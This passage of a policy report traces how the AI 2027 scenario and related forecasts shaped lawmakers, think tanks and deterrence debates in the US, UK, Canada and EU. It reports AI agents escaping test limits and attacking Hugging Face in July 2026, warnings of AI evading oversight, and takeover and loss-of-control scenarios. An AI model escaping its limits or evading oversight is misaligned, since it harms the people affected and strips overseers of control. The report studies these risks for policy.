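Technology companies lobbied hard for the ban. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, announced an advertising campaign costing at least a million dollars. But Republicans were divided. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, opposed the ban in the *Washington Post*, and Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Rand Paul reportedly asked their party's leader to take it out. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

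That vote was less of a victory for AI regulation than it looks. Cruz himself voted with the majority once the ban was clearly going to fail, and many senators were defending their states' right to pass laws on any subject, including children's safety online. A senator could oppose the ban without having any opinion about superintelligence. Hawley, who did worry about superintelligence, invited Kokotajlo to testify 15 months later.

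Trump's AI Action Plan soon revived the idea by proposing to limit federal AI funding for states with restrictive rules. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still had to comply with SB 53 when it took effect in January 2026.

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules like California's, which the order could not do. Unlike the 2025 ban, it would replace them with federal rules, and its licensed verifiers make these stricter than SB 53 for the largest companies. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears might reasonably accept that trade. But states could not later pass tougher rules on transparency or audits, and Congress is slow to update its laws.

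### One question in the House of Lords

The only known reference to either scenario by name in the UK Parliament came on 22 January 2026. Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town, a Labour peer, spoke of "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" (Hansard, the official record of debates, 2026). He asked how the government was preparing the country and working with international partners. Since the Lords had no specialist AI committee that year, he also asked whether members of the House could work together more closely across departments.

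This is a named reference by a legislator, the strongest of the three grades. But Pitkeathley mentioned *AI 2027* only as a reason to prepare, without giving a date for AGI or asking anyone to slow down. Lord Leong, answering for the government, listed the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and its network of foreign partners, but did not mention the scenario. Nobody is known to have cited "Situational Awareness" in either House, though a passing reference in Hansard would be easy to miss.

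Other peers pressed Leong harder. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked what specific mechanisms would keep people in control of increasingly autonomous AI. Leong replied that progress had never been free of risk, brought up the moon landing and Henry Ford, and moved on to the £500 million the government was investing in British AI. He also told another peer that the institute does "all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any products are rolled out". The institute cannot promise that, because it tests models only under voluntary agreements with the companies, as Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, pointed out a week later. He wanted the government to consult on making the tests compulsory.

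Pitkeathley's remark about a committee recalls Marsh's proposal for a joint select committee of Congress. A month earlier, in a Commons debate on AI safety (Hansard, 2025), the MP Iqbal Mohamed had proposed a dedicated select committee on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said that her committee had already looked at some of the challenges AI poses for regulation. Mohamed replied that the other affected committees needed to be represented too, because AI would affect every function of government. Onwurah added that each committee was already looking at AI, which Mohamed said he was glad to hear. His argument resembles Marsh's about Congress, but the people he thanked for helping him prepare his speech included two from the campaign group PauseAI and the author of a book on superintelligence and extinction, and nobody from the AI Futures Project.

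### The campaign behind the speeches

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, was a more direct source of ideas for British lawmakers than either scenario. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 125 lawmakers supported the group's campaign to have superintelligence formally recognised as a threat to national and global security. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, was leading the campaign.

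ControlAI helped with at least two debates in January 2026. In the first, on 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked the group for helping him prepare his speech. In his question to the government, he quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, who had warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". According to Hansard (2026), Fairfax wanted Britain to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent anyone from building it on British soil, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years left, and Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, feared there were fewer.

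Fairfax described companies racing to build AI that improves itself, "possibly leading to a superintelligence explosion". This is very close to the plot of *AI 2027*, but he cited MI5, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies, and recommended the film *Ex Machina* on the problem of switching an AI off. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, raised ideas close to another part of the scenario authors' programme. He noted that advanced AI depends on chips made with a small number of specialised machines, and asked who should have access to the chips and whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms. Marsh also wants to use chips to control AI, though mainly to verify a deal with China.

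Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, opened the second debate on 29 January and also thanked ControlAI. He asked for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He cited an essay by Amodei and a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined (Hansard, 2026).

Hunt's best argument came from the history of fertility treatment. In the 1980s, when scientists could keep human embryos alive for only two days, a committee under Mary Warnock recommended that they should not experiment on embryos older than 14 days. Britain had settled the moral question before it had to, and its researchers benefited from clear rules. The comparison supports acting early. It is less helpful on enforcement, because Britain can inspect its own fertility clinics but not a data centre in Texas.

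Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI, or help others to, while Trump was in the White House. She proposed instead that AI researchers be required to tell the government what they were working on and how far they had got. Kokotajlo asks for similar disclosure, but to the public as well. She gave no sign of having taken the idea from him, and it is a natural one for someone with her background in security.

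Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred to regulate AGI. He expected the next generation of frontier models to reach AGI, a forecast that sounds as bold as Aschenbrenner's but is more modest because his standard for AGI was low. He used a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, on which level 1 is equal to an unskilled person and level 5 outperforms everyone, and he counted systems as AGI from level 2.

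These peers talked much more about losing control, and much less about beating China, than the members of Congress who questioned witnesses in June 2025. ControlAI's work explains this better than either scenario does. Another reason may be that Britain has less to lose by stopping the race, since it cannot realistically win.

### The government's own scenarios

British officials began writing AI scenarios before either text appeared. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, created its first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how well countries would cooperate, and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team threw out the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative.

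The British team deliberately gave no odds for its five futures, whereas Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to work out what was most likely to happen next. A department can use the five futures to test whether a policy would hold up in each, without first deciding whether AGI is coming.

The updated set, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), includes a future called "Take-Off". In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing. The officials also state that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments don't intervene. Each page carries a notice that the publication is not a statement of policy.

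"Take-Off" has the same elements as *AI 2027*, but its reference list has no entry under Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author. For evidence of rapid progress, the officials cite METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which had risen from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. They worked on the update with the AI Security Institute, whose staff test frontier models and could see from their own tests, without reading a scenario, that AI was improving quickly.

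### Britain's missing bill

The British government accepts much of the scenarios' account of the future. In December 2025, it told Parliament in a written answer that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When Berger asked in February 2026 when superintelligence would arrive, Leong said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, replied that most predicted 2040 to 2045 (Hansard, 2026).

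The UK's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it took office in 2024, but its government has not produced a law. In January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Colgrain complained that the government had stalled, leaving companies expecting heavy regulation without knowing what it would be. Onwurah told MPs in the December debate that the Secretary of State would legislate where she saw a need but had not committed to an AI bill. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about legislation again in July 2026, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", a name that suggests safety was not its main purpose.

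In the December debate, several MPs cited examples from abroad. Mohamed praised the European Union, California and New York for leading on AI governance. But Shockat Adam, another independent, said intense lobbying in California had killed a bill against catastrophic harm despite overwhelming public support. He was evidently referring to SB 1047, and didn't mention that Newsom had signed its successor ten weeks earlier.

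Ministers rely instead on the AI Security Institute's good relations with the companies. In June 2026, a minister told the Lords that the institute was among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This was an achievement, and probably gave the British government better information than most others had. But four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had suspended foreigners' access to two of those models, and the next speaker raised the deadline of less than 90 minutes that Trump had given Anthropic. The institute's access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of American companies.

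In January, Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, had warned that Britain would come to rely on a few foreign suppliers long before any dramatic accident, and would then be unable to inspect or replace their systems. The government's answer is to spend £1.6 billion on British AI firms and hardware. This may make Britain less dependent, but the spending comes with no requirement for companies to report dangerous models.

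OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the subject more urgent. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister, began with the agents that had escaped their test limits and asked for an update. An article in PoliticsHome used the same incident to argue for an amendment to a cyber security bill that would add a "kill switch" to protect critical infrastructure from autonomous AI. Because the incident had actually happened, it supported their case in a way that *AI 2027* could not.

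### A footnote in Canada

In Canada, a report on a workshop that the government helped to organise cites *AI 2027*. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank called the Centre for International Governance Innovation brought together about 30 people in Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*. A footnote lists *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, among seven examples of AI scenario studies.

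The workshop took place eight days before *AI 2027* came out, so the scenario's publication can't have prompted the discussion, and the reference to it must have been added afterwards. Participants discussed a world with a "rogue" superintelligence that nobody controls, and another in which a single actor controls one and could become a global tyrant. These are roughly the two endings of *AI 2027*. Canadian officials therefore knew of both possibilities before they could read the scenario online.

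The think tank published the report and the opinions in it are those of its two authors, so the footnote is not quite a named reference by an official. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also cite the Gladstone study by Harris and Harris, on who should command a superintelligence. This is one way, though an indirect one, that some of the thinking in Aschenbrenner's circle could have reached readers in Ottawa.

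They go further than anything in White House policy, recommending that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years and prevent anyone from building either until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. This resembles the verified delay in Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published later. They also recommend that, if the leading AI powers won't cooperate, other governments lay the foundations of an agreement those powers can join later. This would let Canada contribute without waiting for Washington, though an agreement that neither the United States nor China had signed would not restrain the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

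### Europe's code of practice

The European Union had decided to regulate powerful AI models before either scenario existed. Its institutions agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, six months before "Situational Awareness" appeared. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

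The scenarios could have influenced only the details, which are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The drafters had time to read both texts. The code's safety chapter covers loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to assess these risks, protect their model weights, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and not retaliate against whistleblowers. These commitments resemble several of the scenario authors' requests, although most of what the companies disclose goes to officials and not to the public.

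The first draft already listed both loss of control and the use of AI to automate AI research. It came out in November 2024, five months before *AI 2027*, so that scenario can't have been the source. Aschenbrenner's writing conceivably could have been, but Biden's officials had included the same danger in their memorandum the month before, and AI researchers had been discussing it for much longer.

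Industry groups tried to weaken or delay the rules. In late June 2025, a trade association for technology companies called for a pause in implementing the AI Act, and a new draft of the code simplified the measures on risk but kept the sections on outside evaluation, according to Transformer. The Commission published the final version on 10 July. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act is binding, and a company that refuses to sign has to show that it meets its obligations some other way. American companies that sell their models in Europe therefore have legal duties there that Congress has not imposed.

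## How did think tanks and policy researchers respond?

Policy researchers argued mainly about how fast AI would change the world and whether the United States should race to AGI. People who agreed on one question often disagreed on the other. Some who took superintelligence seriously thought a race would invite sabotage or war, while a prominent sceptic of sudden change wanted stricter rules for AI companies than Biden or Trump had imposed.

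### Short timelines as a planning case

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, endorsed *AI 2027* the day the scenario came out. In *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), the group called it "a timeline we need to take seriously" and used it to argue for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, which had already been its chief recommendation for Trump's AI Action Plan. The Center wasn't a neutral judge, because its founder, Thomas Larsen, co-wrote the scenario. Its best argument is that the United States should deal with the risks now, whether superintelligence is one year away or ten.

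RAND, a research organisation that has advised the Pentagon for decades, took a similar position before *AI 2027* was public. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity nine days before the scenario came out. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people in the profession. His five problems were:

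- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as the ability to cripple an enemy's cyber defences in one strike
- a slower shift in the balance of power as armies adopt AGI
- expert help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons
- an AI that escapes its developers and acts independently
- instability caused by the race to AGI itself

The last two are close to the plot of *AI 2027*, so senators could have got these ideas from RAND without hearing of Kokotajlo. Mitre wanted officials to learn what the technology could do, experiment with it, and plan for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

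Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, explained why such plans make sense even for people who doubt that AGI is near. They pointed out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's plans. Officials could see many of the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the worst outcomes. This is a good argument for preparations such as contingency plans, which do little harm if AGI never arrives. It helps much less with choices that could do serious harm if they prove wrong, because there are at least two worst cases to plan for. Officials who most fear a Chinese lead will want to speed up AI development, while those who most fear losing control of AI will want to slow it down.

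Other researchers also avoided relying on 2027. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and called for a European preparedness plan. Their definition of AGI covers only "most economically useful cognitive work", so it is somewhat easier to meet than the usual one.

The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere with two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could threaten global stability, even though timelines are uncertain and people disagree about what "AGI" means. They thought the risks grow as systems become more capable, rather than beginning at a single milestone. Lieu later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. The meeting documents that a sponsor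 of the bill had contact with people who study AGI, but there is no record that the scenario authors took part.

### Why a race might invite sabotage

Dean Ball had complained that the USCC gave Congress no real case for its proposed Manhattan Project. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They accepted that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, so they doubted that China would do nothing while the United States built it.

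Hendrycks later defended the idea with a colleague, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone possessed superintelligence could quickly invent weapons its rivals could not match. It might even be able to defeat their nuclear deterrents.
2. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use superintelligence peacefully.
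3. The most likely way to get so far ahead is fully automated AI research. But a country that automates its research might also lose control of the result, which would threaten its rivals too.
4. The rivals therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project, and they have the means. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most labs have lax security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile.
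5. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing, so it holds back, and the threat of sabotage restrains its rivals in the same way.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds. Sabotage might start with covert interference in a training run and, if the rival kept going, end with physical attacks on data centres.

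Hendrycks and Khoja know how dangerous this could be, so they want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage and in what order responses would escalate. They also want ways to verify where chips are and to inspect data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will give suspicious governments a reason to accept inspections, which could later support a treaty. Marsh wants much the same information but is unsure about preparing for sabotage.

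MAIM also fits badly with Aschenbrenner's demand for secure labs. A lab that keeps out hackers is better protected against theft but harder to sabotage quietly, and the proposal asks countries not to harden their projects so much that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence together with some forms of cooperation, warns that if AI projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

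Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached the same conclusion about the race by a different method, game theory, in "The Manhattan Trap". According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they found that a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous for international stability than the nuclear arms race. It would make war between great powers and loss of control more likely, and would undermine liberal democracy.

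### Would the threat work?

The most detailed published objections came from RAND. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* builds on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr. Mazarr thinks the threat of attack isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is no obvious point at which to attack, so each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a conflict. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

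Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. The red line they name is a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation with no human involvement. They cite projections that superintelligence would follow in months to years, while one critic had warned that it might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to react. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how devastating it would have to be.

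This comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone would notice a power grid failure, but research inside a company could pass from people to AI without any visible event. A foreign government would have to find out how much human supervision remained and then decide whether it was too little. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) similarly argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe reliably than advocates of MAIM admit.

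Hendrycks and Khoja concede that if talks fail, a country can learn from an early act of sabotage that it has crossed a line. This is very close to the accident Mazarr fears, because that country might not have known the line was there. MAIM would be safer if companies published what happens in their research clusters, as Kokotajlo wants. But a country that had agreed to publish all this might need the threat of sabotage only to enforce the agreement, if at all.

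Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and the United States would try to learn as much as possible about Chinese progress. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which includes protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, and dispersing data centres so that no single strike could disable them all. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, as part of a plan that neither tries to win the race nor restricts its pace.

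Mazarr doesn't rely on threats because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would suddenly be able to dominate the others. He expected discrete incidents first, including some in which AI systems cause harm that nobody intended. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an incident of this kind. But it doesn't rule out a sudden leap later, and if *AI 2027* is right about automated research, promises and stronger infrastructure would probably not be enough.

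### The case for slow change

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They use "normal" to mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. They think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical ones, but they expect this to happen gradually and to leave plenty of work for people, including controlling AI.

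Their argument depends on the gap between inventing something and putting it to use. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Some people start using the products, and organisations and habits adapt later. A high test score reflects progress in the first stage but is weak evidence that the products are useful. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces this focus on adoption to a 2024 book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor see many more regulatory, practical and economic obstacles than *AI 2027* does.

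If change is slow, governments have time to learn and correct their mistakes. The essay therefore advises governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty and to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. To counter AI-assisted hacking, for example, a government would help defenders find and fix weaknesses rather than count on keeping every dangerous model out of criminals' hands. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, so they see little point in a treaty to delay it.

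The theory in *AI as Normal Technology* is hard to test. Its companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, calls it strange that interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. The theory is about adoption, so one model's performance, whether weak or impressive, is not good evidence for or against it. The guide even considers whether the view might be "almost tautological". *AI 2027*, by contrast, gives dates that readers can check.

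Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a similar argument about adoption in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, an interview recorded in June 2026. He rejected the belief that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead for good. A company that wants to use a new model has to settle whether its customers must agree and who is liable if something goes wrong. The country also has to build data centres and power plants. In China he had seen companies concentrate on applications, such as AI cameras that inspect high-speed trains. He thought the race might depend less on who builds the best model than on who uses AI most widely.

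Mallaby nevertheless wants a federal agency to run compulsory tests on frontier models before release and block any that would help someone build a bioweapon or carry out a cyberattack. He compares it to the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft. His main fear is that a Chinese company will release an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which every criminal group could then use. He said the Trump administration officials he had met talked about staying ahead of China but had "zero to say" about this problem. His case for compulsory testing doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI, so an official could support it without accepting anything in *AI 2027*.

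Mallaby's obstacles are less relevant to the central step of the scenario, in which OpenBrain uses Agent-4 on its own research in its own data centres. It doesn't need a hospital or a railway to sign a contract first. Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger objection that research itself might need slow feedback from the outside world.

### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, Georgetown's CSET hosted a workshop where Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan also signed. The essay, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement.

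Both camps agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Until then, whenever AI automates one part of a job, some other part will limit the overall speed, and displaced workers can probably move to other tasks. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade.

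Researchers disagree about how soon strong AGI will come. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it inside a lab, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve. They expect that for at least 50 years there will be many jobs that people do better than the best AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland reply that a strong AGI would match the best humans at learning new tasks, so it could take over whatever part of the work was causing delays. They think AI companies will more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within ten years. Scott Alexander also wrote a reply, "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". A year later, *AI is not normal technology* made several of the same points with newer evidence.

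Automated research is therefore the best test of the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if companies achieve it. However, if Kokotajlo and his co-authors are right, governments would get the decisive evidence just as they were running out of time to act.

The forecast dates have also changed. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published *AI 2027*, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for the other two. By November 2025, the medians were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Larsen's median for superintelligence was 2030, which he himself considered rather late. A government that had tied its policy to these estimates would have had to revise it twice in 16 months.

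In the joint essay, both camps also call for companies to be open about their safety measures, with independent auditors and stronger whistleblower protections, and for more technical expertise in government. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put more weight on alignment because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail once it becomes superhuman.

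This makes the scenarios' influence harder to prove. People who reject the forecast in *AI 2027* also support requests 5 (AI experts in government), 9 (disclosure by companies) and 10 (whistleblower protection). When California protects whistleblowers or Congress considers compulsory audits, either camp may have influenced the legislators, or neither. A cap on research computing or a treaty to delay superintelligence would be stronger evidence of the scenarios' influence, because neither is among the 11 points of agreement.

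### Scenarios as a test of policy

Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their method in an April 2025 podcast, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo said that many people have a vague idea of the future and find that it contradicts itself when they write it down. He and Lifland had run sessions in which participants spent a few hours writing a history of the coming decades. Several described rapid progress in the next few years, then a gap of perhaps 15 years before superintelligence. When they couldn't explain what would happen during the gap, they predicted that superintelligence would arrive sooner.

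The exercise exposes an inconsistency, but it may also push people towards early dates. A long delay with no cause looks like a flaw in a story, even though real technologies often stall for reasons nobody foresaw. Kokotajlo said that he and his co-authors would have written a range of futures given unlimited time, and he did not claim that *AI 2027* would come true in detail.

Kokotajlo later applied the method to policy and called it "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI turn out not to work when someone writes out, year by year, what would happen if a government adopted them. His own *AI 2040: Plan A* is an example. In it, nothing important happens in the United States until the country reaches a deal with China. He came to regret this because he now favours regulation at home first. The weakness would have been easier to miss in a list of recommendations,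 which would not have shown the order of events.

RAND uses scenarios differently, by putting people in a crisis and asking them to decide what to do. Girven reports 52 sessions of about two hours each, based on nine AGI crises and totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. In Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, the players acted as the committee of senior officials that advises the President on national security. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing usual government procedures.

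That result is a reason to be careful with a single fast scenario, because drastic measures may look unavoidable to readers who accept its timetable without question. One remedy is to present several scenarios at once. A RAND newsletter describes eight, including one in which AGI strengthens the United States, one in which it helps China, and one in which the world halts development after a large AI malfunction. Officials are less likely to mistake any of the eight for a prediction, but they get less help in deciding which to prepare for first.

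### How likely is a convincing story?

Adding detail to a story often makes it easier to believe, even though each detail is another thing that has to come true and so can only lower the probability of the whole. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher odds on average, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

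*AI 2027* is a chain of this kind, and Kokotajlo told Frazier that his team had estimated the milestones separately. Suppose that an official reads the darker ending and assigns odds to each step. These numbers are invented:

- a company builds a superhuman coder by the end of 2028: 50%
- if so, AI takes over all of its AI research within a year: 60%
- if so, this leads to superintelligence within another year: 50%
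- if so, people fail to control it: 40%

The probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6%. The official thinks each step is about as likely as not, and might finish the story feeling the same about the ending. If the story also requires Chinese spies to steal the model, which the official thinks is 50% likely given everything else, the total falls to 3%, even though the theft makes the story more exciting and perhaps more believable.

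Careless multiplication can also make the danger look too small. The overall chance that AI takes over the research on this schedule is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the official multiplied this 30% by the 50% for the superhuman coder, that would count the first step twice and give 15%, half the correct figure. Each probability in the chain has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

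The 6% also covers disaster on only one schedule. Suppose that if the superhuman coder misses the 2028 deadline, it still has an 80% chance of arriving later, and the other odds stay the same. This adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048, or 4.8%, and brings the total to 10.8%. So the official could think the story as written is very unlikely and still put the chance of the disaster it describes at about one in nine.

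The relevant figure depends on the policy. Whistleblower protection could help on either schedule, so the official should judge it by the 10.8%. It would also be useful if superintelligence never came. A law that took effect in 2031 could help only with the remaining 4.8%, because superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030 on the first schedule.

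## Who dismissed the scenarios as alarmism, and how strong is their case?

The best-known attacks on AI "doomers" targeted company bosses, safety campaigners and their funders, and fear of AI in general. Hardly any named "Situational Awareness" or *AI 2027*. When President Trump called talk of an AI takeover a hoax, he was answering Dario Amodei and other industry leaders, not Aschenbrenner or Kokotajlo. If he is right, though, the AI takeover in the darker ending of *AI 2027* is unrealistic too.

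David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI, came closest to attacking the scenario. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He argued instead that the leading models had similar benchmark scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising instead of one becoming best at everything. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted this evidence with approval. His description fits the plot of *AI 2027* fairly well, but he was dismissing a whole group of forecasts. He also wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

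Sacks later targeted people, and in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by rich effective altruists (Fortune, 2025). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters worry about AI. In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026), and in August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

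On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump published a series of posts that called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology (NDTV, *SICK Conspiracy*). He then told the All-In Summit in Los Angeles by speakerphone that the robots would not take over. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Trump offered no argument about what AI systems can do. In the same posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that he thought at least some of the dangers were real.

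On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams reported that he said in the same speech that he had renamed AI because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. "Superintelligence" was his new name for AI, so he was promising to encourage AI of every kind. But he also said that he would not rein it in, and he made no exception for systems better than the best humans.

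House Speaker Mike Johnson was much milder. He warned against rushing AI legislation on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 13 September, according to WLRN. Someone who believed every word of *AI 2027* could agree with that warning, though probably only for a short time.

### Are the dates wrong?

Sacks declared the forecasts wrong before they could have come true. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't have a superhuman coder until March 2027, and its research speeds up dramatically only after that, so similar benchmark scores in August 2025 were weak evidence against the scenario. He did notice one real miss. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had imagined OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind in late 2025, but later judged that the top American companies were no more than two months apart.

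The authors' own forecasts did move later that year. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 row is calculated from the shift of about 18 months that the team reported that month.

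| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
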